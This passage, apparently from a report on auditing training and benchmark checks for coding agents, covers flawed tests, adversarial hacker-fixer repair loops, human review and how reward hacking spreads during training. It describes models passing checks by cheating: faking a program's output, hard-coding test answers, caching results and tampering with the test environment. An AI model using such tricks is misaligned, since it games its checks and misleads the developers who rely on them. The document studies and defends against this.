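The usual test for software tasks is whether a check fails on the code before the repair and passes on the code after it. This covers the top two rows of the table and would have exposed the one-third of GPT-6-astra's checks that rejected everything. But it tries the check on only two versions of the code, and most of what a model produces in training is somewhere between them.

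The DeepSWE benchmark has some of the most carefully written checks that *Veritas* examined. *Veritas* tested them by removing one block of changes at a time from the true repair for each task. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete repairs still got full marks. In τ²-bench, the checks for 33 tasks rejected an agent that did nothing, but they accepted at least one near miss. On average, these checks caught only 53% of the near misses.

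The before-and-after test also doesn't compare the check with the instruction. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes checks that test functions the instruction never mentions, and checks that require a spelling mistake from the original repair. The original repair passes the second kind of check because it contains the mistake, but an agent that spells the word correctly fails.

The team therefore had an AI agent review each task. The reviewer reads the instruction and the tests, explores the code, and judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Several runs vote on the answer. On tasks that people had labelled, it did well on clarity but less well on whether the tests match:

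| What the reviewer receives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, environment and tests | 73.47% | 76.60% |
| The same, with worked examples | 78.72% | 78.72% |
| The same, with worked examples and the true repair | 75.93% | 87.23% |

Precision here is the share of approved tasks whose tests match, and recall is the share of matching tasks that the reviewer approves. The percentages fit a sample with 47 matching tasks. In that case, showing the reviewer the true repair raised the number of approvals from 47 to 54, adding four correct approvals and three wrong ones.

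The team considers the version with the true repair the best because it has the highest combined score. For a filter, though, precision arguably matters more, and about a quarter of the tasks that this version approves still have tests that don't match the instruction. With so few tasks, the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 37%.

Even so, filtering seems to help. The team trained an internal Qwen model with and without the filter. The filtered run did better on two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about as well on SWE-bench Verified. The team reports these gains only as training curves, so their size and reliability are unclear.

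The reviewer also found that faulty tasks were much more common among tasks the model never solved. The model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, so removing these tasks mainly saves computing time. Tasks that the model sometimes passes for the wrong reason are more harmful, and the before-and-after test can't identify them.

### Variations, near misses and broken checks

A program can derive many test attempts from a reference solution. *Veritas* made near misses by removing one step or changing one value to an adjacent one, such as booking the flight a day late. It made permitted variations by adding something harmless, such as an extra database query. That variation alone would have exposed the bank check that rejected a read-only query. For a check that gives graded scores, the same attempts can be used to estimate selection error.

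Removing something from a correct solution doesn't always make it wrong. When the researchers removed single lines from the DeepSWE repairs instead of whole blocks, the shortened repairs still got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation. Somebody has to confirm that a damaged attempt is really wrong before counting its pass as a flaw in the check.

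Wrong attempts are easy to make, and the researchers tried adding a step to their pipeline that gave the model writing a check more of them to practise on. The step did not improve agreement with the official verdicts enough for them to keep it. This is unsurprising, because most errors in generated checks are false rejections, which wrong attempts can't reveal.

Even a large set of attempts may leave parts of a check untested. A mutation test can reveal these gaps by breaking one part of the check and rerunning it on all the attempts. If no verdict changes, the attempts don't test that part.

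Suppose someone deletes the three-word list from the sorting check. The function that uses alphabetical order now passes, so the attempts reveal the change. If someone deletes the empty list instead, all four verdicts stay the same. Adding a function that crashes on an empty list would reveal that deletion. Deleting the list *pear, fig* also leaves the verdicts the same, because the function that returns its input unchanged still fails on the three-word list. A change that affects no verdicts can therefore mean either that an attempt is missing or that a condition is redundant.

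Yin and colleagues broke their official checks in 1,410 ways, between 2 and 11 per task, and running the test attempts revealed every break. This is good evidence that the attempts cover the conditions in those checks. It doesn't show whether the checks are missing any conditions, because a mutation can only alter what is already in a check. For example, no mutation of the sorting check would reveal that it needs a list with a repeated word.

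*Veritas* applied all its steps to τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but skipped the repeated runs and mutation tests on Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, so the official verdicts on those two benchmarks are less certain.

### When the label and the verdict disagree

If a check fails an attempt labeled correct, either the check or the label may be wrong. Both teams settled such disagreements by going back to what the task requires. Agreement between the check and the label does not prove that both are right, because the person who labels an attempt and the author of the check can misread the instruction in the same way.

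Yin and colleagues also record which version of the check judged which version of an attempt, so that an old verdict isn't attributed to a repaired check. They look for pairs of attempts that have opposite labels but give the check identical information. No check can judge both correctly, so the remedy is to give the check more evidence or correct a label.

A third possibility is that the check never ran properly, as happened when the bank check failed its own sample solution. Yin and colleagues recommend recording "could not run" separately from "failed", so that nobody mistakes a technical problem for a wrong attempt.

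### Searching for attempts that fool a check

People tend to think of the same few wrong attempts, so it helps to generate more automatically. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to see where it goes wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to checks for mathematical answers, function calls and short programs. Its program takes a task with a known answer and produces altered responses, for example one that mentions the right number but gives a different final answer. It runs each response through a lenient check and a strict one, and someone inspects the responses on which the two checks disagree.

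The lenient checks accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong function calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray planted the faults and chose the altered responses, so these figures demonstrate the method but don't show how common such faults are.

Ray's tests of existing open-source tools are more informative. One mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is a fault depends on whether the instructions required that marking. A second checker accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and all 40 correct ones, but it could read only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for the first. Ray warns that a check can falsely accept fewer responses just by recognising fewer formats. A third tool, for function calls, accepted none of 80 wrong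 responses because it couldn't read any of them.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* instead takes its wrong attempts from the model that is about to be trained. The audit collects 16 solutions to each programming exercise and counts how many pass the original tests (about three tests per exercise) but fail a much larger set of about 105. Exercises with more of these wrong solutions before training also tended to have more of them rewarded by the original tests during training. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both put the exercises in exactly the same order.

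The larger set of tests is also sometimes wrong. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it, using rules that people had settled, confirmed only 48% as wrong. For two other models, the shares were 45% and 63%. The audit takes little effort and shows which tests need attention, but it can't predict how much damage they will do. In this experiment, the damage was very small, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

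### Attacking and repairing in turn

A stronger method is to ask a capable model to cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass the checks of 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models saw only the instructions, yet they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A judge model separated the cheating from honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes in its judgments on the 49 tasks they inspected. The models often faked whatever the check looked at. In a task about configuring a virtual screen, for example, one model replaced the program that reports the screen's resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

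The researchers then used three AI agents to repair such checks in a loop:

1. A *hacker* tries to pass the check without doing the task. If it fails three times, the loop stops.
2. A *fixer* changes the check to block the trick.
3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop undoes the change.

The loop includes a solver because a fixer can easily block legitimate solutions along with the trick. For KernelBench, a benchmark about writing fast code for graphics processors, the researchers saved time by running the reference solution instead of a solver. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code. The test missed this because it covered only one correct attempt, the reference solution, which didn't load code that way.

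Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and the fixer, with access to the check's code. Stronger models then attacked the repaired checks without seeing the code:

| Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published tricks | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own tricks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7's own tricks | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, published tricks | 50% | 39% |
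| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own tricks | 39% | 17% |

The two benchmarks probably differ so much because the KernelBench tasks all share one check. A repair found on one task therefore protects all the others, and the researchers needed to test only one repaired check. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, so fewer repairs help with other tasks.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar loop but runs the check in a separate environment, so the attacker has fewer ways to interfere with it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that this method reduced Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%, which means about one attack in eight still works.

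A check that withstands attacks from one model may still fail against a stronger one. Rajan had models write false repairs for 49 software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's repairs passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5's passed on 57.8% on average over three runs, and on 35 of the 49 tasks in at least one run. These rates count any repair that passes the tests but behaves differently from the true one, and some of those differences may be harmless. Sonnet 5.5's rate falls to 21.8% if we count only differences involving a case that the task describes.

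Some attacks pass a check because they are correct solutions. When Rajan withheld the true repair from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of the 91 supposedly false repairs that passed were the true repair, because solving the problem was the easiest way to pass. A loop that treats every pass as a fault in the check would then change the check to reject correct work.

Repairs to a check need testing too. When a model wrote additional tests to block the false repairs, 61.9% of the tests rejected the true repair. Running each new test on the true repair identifies these so they can be removed, but the remaining tests may not block the false repairs. Rajan used a judge model to predict which tests would, then ran the tests to check. Of the 61 tests the judge classified as blocking a false repair, 30 did not. After removing tests that rejected the true repair, the judge was still wrong about 16 of 42. It classified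 seven vulnerable tasks as fixed, but only one was.

Zeng and colleagues avoided this by running every new check against both the attack and the reference solutions. In one task, the agent has to make encryption code faster. A submission that stored its answers and reused them when an input repeated appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The repaired check changes the input on every timed run, so stored answers no longer help.

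### Whether one model can review another's checks

A second model is a useful reviewer only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faulty checks, together they miss only 4% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they both miss the same checks.

Models can share blind spots. In Yin and colleagues' study, GPT-6-astra left the bank's dispute query out of its checks for two tasks, each written in a different harness, and three of its checks for shop tasks failed to recognise headphones as an office item. In *Veritas*, GLM-5.2 worked in eight harnesses to write checks for a task that involved locating damage in a metal plate. Three of the checks accepted a placeholder that always gave the centre as the location. For one Terminal-Bench task, two models from different vendors both guessed what the exact answer should be, and both of their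 checks rejected the correct solution. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often models make the same mistake.

Rajan measured agreement on a larger sample of 169 repairs that had passed their tests but behaved differently from the true repair on a case described in the task. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of them wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing those judgements, judged 88 wrong, including 56 of the 60. The two models agreed on 79% of the repairs, with a kappa of 0.58.

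If the two models missed wrong repairs independently and never flagged a correct one, this overlap would imply about 94 wrong repairs in total (60 × 88 / 56), of which they found 92 between them. But the models may not miss repairs independently, and the figures don't count wrong repairs that look right to both. A fresh copy of Opus 5.5 judged 40 of the same cases and agreed with the original Opus on 90% and with Sonnet on 88%, a difference of one case. This gives no sign that copies of one model agree more often than two different models do. However, all the reviewers came from one company, and no person labelled any of the repairs.

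An experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that two leading models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs when those programs had passed the tests. Even the better of the two was much worse at recognising its own errors than a weaker model's. This may be because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to spot, and a test of whether authorship itself matters was inconclusive. The paper also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2024) that using a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of correct labels needed from another source.

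Model reviewers do better when someone can test the faults they report. In *Veritas*, the AI auditor of Agents' Last Exam reported 723 possible faults, and a second model kept 158 of them after review. The researchers could test 70 of these by running an example. The tests confirmed 36, refuted 2 and gave no clear answer on the other 32. One confirmed kind of fault was a check that compared only totals, so it accepted a table that assigned every transaction to an unknown customer.

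The auditor was usually right when a test could decide, but this doesn't show how many faults it missed. The researchers planted only one fault to measure that, and the auditor found it.

Giving a check's reviewer different evidence seems to matter more than using a different model as the reviewer. Zeng and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same programming tasks. The agents that failed had often tested their work against their own reading of the specification, while those that succeeded tended to compare it with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program. A reviewer that only reads the same instruction and code may repeat the mistake of the check's author, whereas running the check on a reference solution provides evidence that the author may have lacked.

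### What a clean sample proves

No developer can test 100,000 checks this thoroughly, so the practical choice is to test a random sample. Suppose someone examines 300 checks and finds no false acceptances. If a share $p$ of all the checks is faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

With 95% confidence, then, at most about 1% of the checks are faulty. Up to about 1,000 of the 100,000 checks could still be faulty. A clean sample of $n$ gives a limit of about $3/n$, so a limit of 100 faulty checks requires a clean sample of about 3,000. Zhou and colleagues' researcher found no false acceptances in 50 attempts, which only limits the false acceptance rate to about 6%.

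This calculation assumes that the examination finds every fault. If it finds only half, the limit doubles to 2%. Claude Sonnet 4 fooled the tests on 39% as many of Rajan's tasks as Sonnet 5.5 did, and an examination that found only 39% of the faults would raise the limit to about 2.6%.

The limit also gives all faults equal weight. A model may learn little from a thousand unrelated faults, but if a thousand faults all come from one program, like the one that counted skipped tests as passes, the model gets a thousand chances during training to discover the same trick.

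More fundamentally, the sample covers only attempts that somebody has already made. If none of the test functions deletes repeated words, the sorting check will appear sound until a model in training writes such a function and is rewarded for it. Sampling more checks would not reveal this fault without a test function that deletes repeated words.

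## Having people approve each check

Testing a check on prepared attempts shows how it behaves, but someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is right for the task. People are fairly good at spotting requirements missing from the task description. They are worse at spotting wrong solutions that a check would accept, and they sometimes overrule correct warnings.

### What an approver sees and decides

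To judge a check, an approver needs the instruction, the check itself and a reference solution. Sample attempts with their verdicts help too, as do warnings from automatic tests. A careful approver of the sorting check would notice that a stored answer puts *plum* before *kiwi*, an order the instruction doesn't require. The approver can then repair the check, add the missing rule to the instruction, or discard the task.

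The order in which people see this material may matter. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers reviewing suspicious coding tasks formed a judgement from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before reading the automatic analysis. Someone who reads a warning first may look only for the fault it describes. Warnings are also more reliable about some faults than others. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a tool in which a language model imitates human reviewers. On 110 tasks, the tool agreed with the majority of reviewers 87.3% of the time on whether the instruction was clear, but only 68.5% on whether the tests were suitable.

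*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewers' decisions in the most detail. The paper presents a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents make substantial changes to real software projects. The team's 23 engineers applied one rule: if a test checks behaviour the reference solution adds, the instruction must state that behaviour, but not how the solution achieves it.

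In one task, the instruction told agents to fall back on a folder's name, so two agents reported *Sample.app*. The test expected *Sample*, because the reference solution removes the *.app* ending. The engineers added a sentence to the instruction saying to remove it. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on incidental details of the reference solution, because stating those details would have given the solution away.

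For each warning, an engineer recorded whether it was correct and cited the file and line. When an engineer changed an instruction, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task using only the new text. The team kept the change only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Most generated checks are never tested this way, because that requires a correct solution from someone who doesn't know what the check's author had in mind.

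### Three developers for every task

Most of the public evidence about approval comes from benchmarks, where a faulty check distorts a score rather than changing what a model learns, as it would in training. But Dan and colleagues note that training environments for coding agents use the same format as benchmarks, a software container with tests. Scale AI, where several of them work, also builds training environments, according to its research site, Scale Labs.

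Benchmarks attract more outside scrutiny than training sets, so their checks are probably better than average. Programmers also wrote most of the tests in these benchmarks, so the evidence is more about people approving human-written checks than model-written ones.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and its tests from the changes that fixed them. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. To qualify, they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague, and again on whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any one developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

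The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious faults and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

In one example of an unfair test, a user had reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The test requires the exact wording of a warning message that the project's developers chose in a discussion agents can't see. Confirming that the test fails before the original fix and passes after it would not expose this fault, because that fix contains the message. A person can see the fault immediately by comparing the test with the report.

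The screening removed some impossible tasks. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from dropping hard tasks. But OpenAI probably also discarded many good tasks, as it concedes.

### Faults that survived the screening

After this screening, more of the 500 tasks were flawed than Epoch AI, a research organisation, believed. It was confident that the share was only 5% to 10%, partly because three people had assessed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

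That rate applies only to these hard cases, but it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are all sound. A model's success on those 362 tasks doesn't prove that they are sound. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that the model had seen some of the material in training. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter name that the instruction left out, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

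The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that depended on details of the original solution. One task is to improve diagrams of Python code, and its test imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests also checked functions that the description left out. In one of these tasks, the original change fixed three problems and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. The developers in 2024 had been looking for both of these faults.

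They had paid less attention to tests that accept wrong solutions, for which their form had only a free-text field. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark may accept solutions that break behaviour its tests don't cover. Others then searched for such solutions. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, also generated plausible wrong solutions and added tests to reject them. Rajan had models write false repairs, as described earlier.

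| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% have serious faults, mostly tests that reject correct solutions |
| *UTBoost* | All 500 tasks | 26 tasks have tests that accept wrong solutions |
| Yu and colleagues | All 500 tasks and the solutions of 30 leading agents | Stronger tests for 50.2% of tasks; 19.78% of accepted solutions fail them |
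| Rajan | 49 tasks from two projects | 22.4% accept a false repair by Claude Sonnet 4, and 57.8% accept one by Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

These percentages can't be averaged, because they measure different errors in different sets of tasks. Audits can also easily go wrong. Rajan's figure was 28.6% in the first version of the paper, and it fell after Rajan found that on three tasks the supposedly false repair was actually the true one.

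Searching harder clearly turns up more lenient checks, though some of the increase could come from new tests that are themselves too strict. The survey *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests on all 500 tasks before the main evaluation. On 53 tasks, they found tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests. This is a rare large-scale record of people reviewing generated checks. Without the review, about one task in nine would have gained an unfair test.

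### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

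The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers picked this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. So people can notice a lenient check when their instructions tell them to look for one.

The repair by Dan and colleagues changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In about half of these, the fault was in the program that runs the tests or in its environment, so reading the instruction and the test would not have revealed it. Automatic audits helped but missed some problems. The last audits flagged 200 tasks, but a final pass over the whole benchmark changed the instructions of 116 more, most of which the audits had not flagged. These changes usually added a requirement that the tests already enforced. The engineers also rejected the audits' warnings on 45 tasks. The most common warning among these was that an instruction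 gave away the solution.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained, so hardly any of them can still reject every correct solution. But the tests can still accept wrong solutions. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the repaired tasks, and it got a false repair past the tests on 23 of them. One task was to write a program that rewrites search queries, and the false repair was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Each of the 23 false repairs failed an additional test that the reference solution passed, although only models judged whether the repairs were wrong.

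This result fits how the engineers worked. They discarded 33 tasks because the tests were insufficient, but they wrote almost no new tests. They also couldn't learn from a colleague's honest solution that a check would accept a dishonest one. Their work made the checks less likely to reject correct solutions, but not much harder to fool.

### A fault outside every test

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built to exploit how benchmarks calculate scores. The agent got full marks on five of eight well-known benchmarks and almost full marks on a sixth, without solving any tasks.

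*Veritas* reports that such an exploit scored 100% on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified. The official program ran the tests in an environment that the agent or its solution could alter, and it accepted whatever result came out. All 93 developers could have read every test correctly and still missed this, because the fault was in the setup used to run all the tests.

Someone therefore has to approve that machinery as well. This takes little work, since one review covers every task that uses it. Dan and colleagues removed much of the danger by copying only the agent's changes into a fresh environment and running the tests there, so a tampered program in the old environment has no effect.

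### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Training sets rarely get three reviewers per task. Rajan examined three public collections of attempts that had passed tests and were meant for training coding agents. Among the attempts that could be compared with a reference solution, a model reviewer judged 6.9% wrong in one collection, 5.4% in another and 2.3% in the third. These are shares of attempts rather than checks, and no person confirmed them, but they give a rough idea of how much wrong work gets through when attempts only have to pass tests.

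Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, vetted its training environments. An automated system reviewed every environment, and people decided what to do about the ones it flagged. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and exploitable or misconfigured ones were piling up faster than its staff could filter or fix them.

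In April, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on all changes to its training environments while staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. Meanwhile, the people responsible for the environments tested and fixed them, and each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, but it does not say how many environments that was.

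Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning. It doesn't explain the mistakes, but reviewers may have been tempted because dismissing a warning takes less time than repairing an environment. Besides wasting computing time, flawed environments can affect how a model behaves. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 exploitable environments was willing to take harmful actions in simulations.

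At Anthropic, people ruled only on the environments that the system had flagged, so its experience does not show how well it would work to have a person approve every check. It does show that the quality of a human decision at the end of the process depends on the time and care people put into it. Other developers may spend less of both. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports, based on conversations with employees, that Chinese laboratories assign too few people to this work, partly because project leaders consider delays too costly. CMLKevin and Sun plan to provide such audits themselves, so they stand to benefit if the claim is believed.

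### Reviewers who hand the work to a model

Human approval also depends on a person doing the judging. Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers have lost their jobs for using AI to do it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, an article based on September 2026 reporting by 404 Media. One worker said colleagues use AI "all the time". Mercor, which supplies such workers, said its contracts prohibit this and that it removes anyone it catches.

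Enforcement is difficult. Under the guidelines, contractors who audit others' work may not use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable, so they have to look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. Carelessness is another problem. One contractor who had worked for several companies admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose.

These accounts are mostly anonymous and concern rating chatbot answers, so they don't show how often people who approve checks do the same. But reading test code is slower and harder than rating an answer, which probably makes the shortcut more tempting. In the worst case, a contractor asks the model that wrote a check whether the check is sound and copies its answer, so the developer records a human approval for a check that only the model has reviewed.

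### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose 200 of 1,000 checks are bad. A reviewer catches 70% of the bad ones but also refuses 10% of the good ones. That leaves 60 bad checks and 720 good ones, so the bad share of the approved checks is

$$\frac{60}{60 + 720} \approx 7.7\%$$

A second reviewer of the same quality then reviews the 780 approved checks. If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, 18 bad checks and 648 good ones remain. If they make the same mistakes, the second reviewer approves all 780.

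| | Bad checks approved | Good checks approved | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One reviewer | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Two independent reviewers | 18 | 648 | 2.7% |
| Two reviewers with identical blind spots | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Automatic tests that remove 150 bad checks, then one reviewer | 15 | 720 | 2.0% |

In the bottom row, automatic tests catch slightly more faulty checks than a second person does, without losing any more good ones. This is somewhat optimistic, because the faults that survive automatic testing are probably also harder for a person to see. Still, running a reference solution exposes any check that rejects everything, so it makes no sense to pay someone to find such checks by reading.

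Real reviewers share some blind spots but not all. SWE-bench Verified gives a rough estimate of how many faulty tasks they miss. The developers who reviewed its 1,699 candidate tasks discarded about 1,160 and kept about 539. If 16% of the kept tasks were faulty, as the later audit suggests, review by three developers missed about 88 faulty tasks. That is at least 1 in 14 of all the faulty tasks, since some discarded tasks may have been sound. Three independent reviewers who each catch 70% of faulty tasks would miss only 1 in 37.

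So either each developer caught fewer than 70% of the faults, or they tended to overlook the same ones. The engineers in 2026 may also have applied a stricter standard. It is plausible that the developers overlooked the same faults, since all three had the same training and answered the same two questions. It might have been more useful for one of them to write a wrong solution that passes the tests.

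### Thirty minutes per check

Reviewing 100,000 checks at 30 minutes each takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A second reviewer who examines only the 78% that the first approved adds 39,000 hours.

Half an hour per check is realistic if automatic tools do most of the searching. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours, or about 33 minutes for each of its 731 tasks. But they spent most of that time on the 200 flagged tasks, at roughly two hours each. Spending two hours on each of the 100,000 checks would take 200,000 hours.

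*Veritas* concludes that expert review can't keep up with the tasks people want to use. This is true for a small research group, but money is not the main obstacle for a large developer. IBTimes Australia mentions pay above $50 an hour for some rating work, and at that rate 50,000 hours cost $2.5 million. Experienced engineers would cost more, but even several times that amount is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. A hundred engineers could work those 50,000 hours in about three months.

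Time is the harder constraint. A developer that changes its environments every week can't wait three months for people to approve its checks, and each repaired check also has to go back to a reviewer.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a process that needs less human review, used on a training set of 1,087 tasks. Two models from different companies rated every test, a program ran the code to confirm suspected faults, and people checked only a sample of the verdicts. Two people each reviewed 15 solutions that the process had labelled as wrongly accepted. One agreed with 10 of the labels and the other with 12, so the labels were mostly right but not reliable enough to use without checking.

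None of these audits compared models trained on the same tasks with and without human approval of the checks. They show how many faults people find and miss, but not how much their approval improves the trained model.

### Seeing that a task asks for the wrong thing

Testing a check can't reveal some faults. Suppose a task asks an agent to free up space on a company's server, and the check accurately measures the free space afterwards. The reference solution passes and the untouched server fails, but an agent that deletes the customer records also passes. Someone who knows what the server is for would ask which files the agent is allowed to delete, and would refuse the task until both the instruction and the check covered this.

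A milder case is the ambiguous return request from Zhou and colleagues' shop, which passed all the automatic filters. A model reviewer might notice such gaps too, but it would be predicting what people want, while the shop's owner can decide.

Approval also makes someone answerable for the decision. When a fault is found during training, the developer can ask the approver why they accepted the check and review others they approved. The SWE-Bench Pro engineers' notes, which give a file and line for every decision, make this kind of review practical. This accountability may also make people more careful, if they have enough time to investigate and the authority to delay a training run.

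## Watching for cheating once training has begun

A check can pass every test beforehand and still fail during training, because training produces far more attempts than a tester would try. A tester might try a few hundred, but the 325 training runs of small language models in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) produced about 59,000 attempts each on average. Each training step also makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely, so a shortcut that no tester saw can become the usual way of earning the reward.

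### How a rare shortcut spreads

Suppose a language model either works honestly, which passes the check 30% of the time, or uses a shortcut that always passes. A simple growth model assumes that each training step multiplies the probability of each strategy by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the strategy's average reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out of their ratio, so after $t$ steps the odds of the shortcut over honest work are

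$$\frac{p_s(t)}{p_h(t)} = \frac{p_s(0)}{p_h(0)}\, e^{\eta\,(r_s - r_h)\,t}$$

If the shortcut initially appears in 0.1% of attempts, its odds are 1 to 999. The reward difference is 0.7, so when $\eta t$ reaches 10, the odds have grown by a factor of $e^7$, or about 1,100, and the shortcut appears in 52% of attempts.

| Learning rate × steps | Attempts using the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
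|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 3% | 32% | 29% |
| 8 | 21% | 45% | 24% |
| 10 | 52% | 67% | 14% |
| 12 | 82% | 87% | 5% |
| 15 | 97% | 98% | 1% |

Someone who watches only the pass rate sees steady improvement, while honest success falls almost to nothing.

A shortcut's being rarer at the start doesn't delay its spread by much. If it starts in 0.1% of attempts, its odds must double about 10 times for it to reach half of all attempts. If it starts in 0.01%, they must double about 13 times. Rare shortcuts are also easy to miss, since a tester who looks at 300 attempts has a 74% chance of never seeing a shortcut that occurs in 0.1% of attempts.

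The difficulty of the task matters much more. If honest work passes only 1% of the time, the shortcut makes up more than half of the attempts once $\eta t$ reaches about 7. If honest work passes 90% of the time, this doesn't happen until $\eta t$ reaches about 69, and the run may well end before then.

### What the growth model leaves out

The formula assumes that the shortcut is present from the start and grows smoothly, but in practice the model has to find it by chance. With 16 attempts per task, a shortcut used in 0.1% of attempts appears in only 1.6% of the groups, so the start of growth depends on luck. The formula also assumes a fixed honest pass rate, although honest work usually improves during training, which narrows the gap. It also covers only one task, while a real run mixes thousands, and what the model learns on one affects the others.

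Deng and colleagues measured how much these omissions matter. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems that contained one of two known loopholes: the model could either supply its own test function or see a few example tests and store their answers. The researchers defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts.

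Cheating sometimes set in later in a model that had cheated more before training than in one that had cheated less, and it set in at different times in repeated runs with identical settings. It set in earlier when the model made more attempts per task, presumably because the model found the loophole sooner. It also set in earlier when training started with the easy tasks. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because honest successes become rare once only hard tasks remain, and the growth model predicts that cheating spreads fastest under those conditions.

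Cheating also spread between tasks. In one of the tasks that contributed most to the spread, the model had to write a program that counts the ways to colour a grid. Its program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

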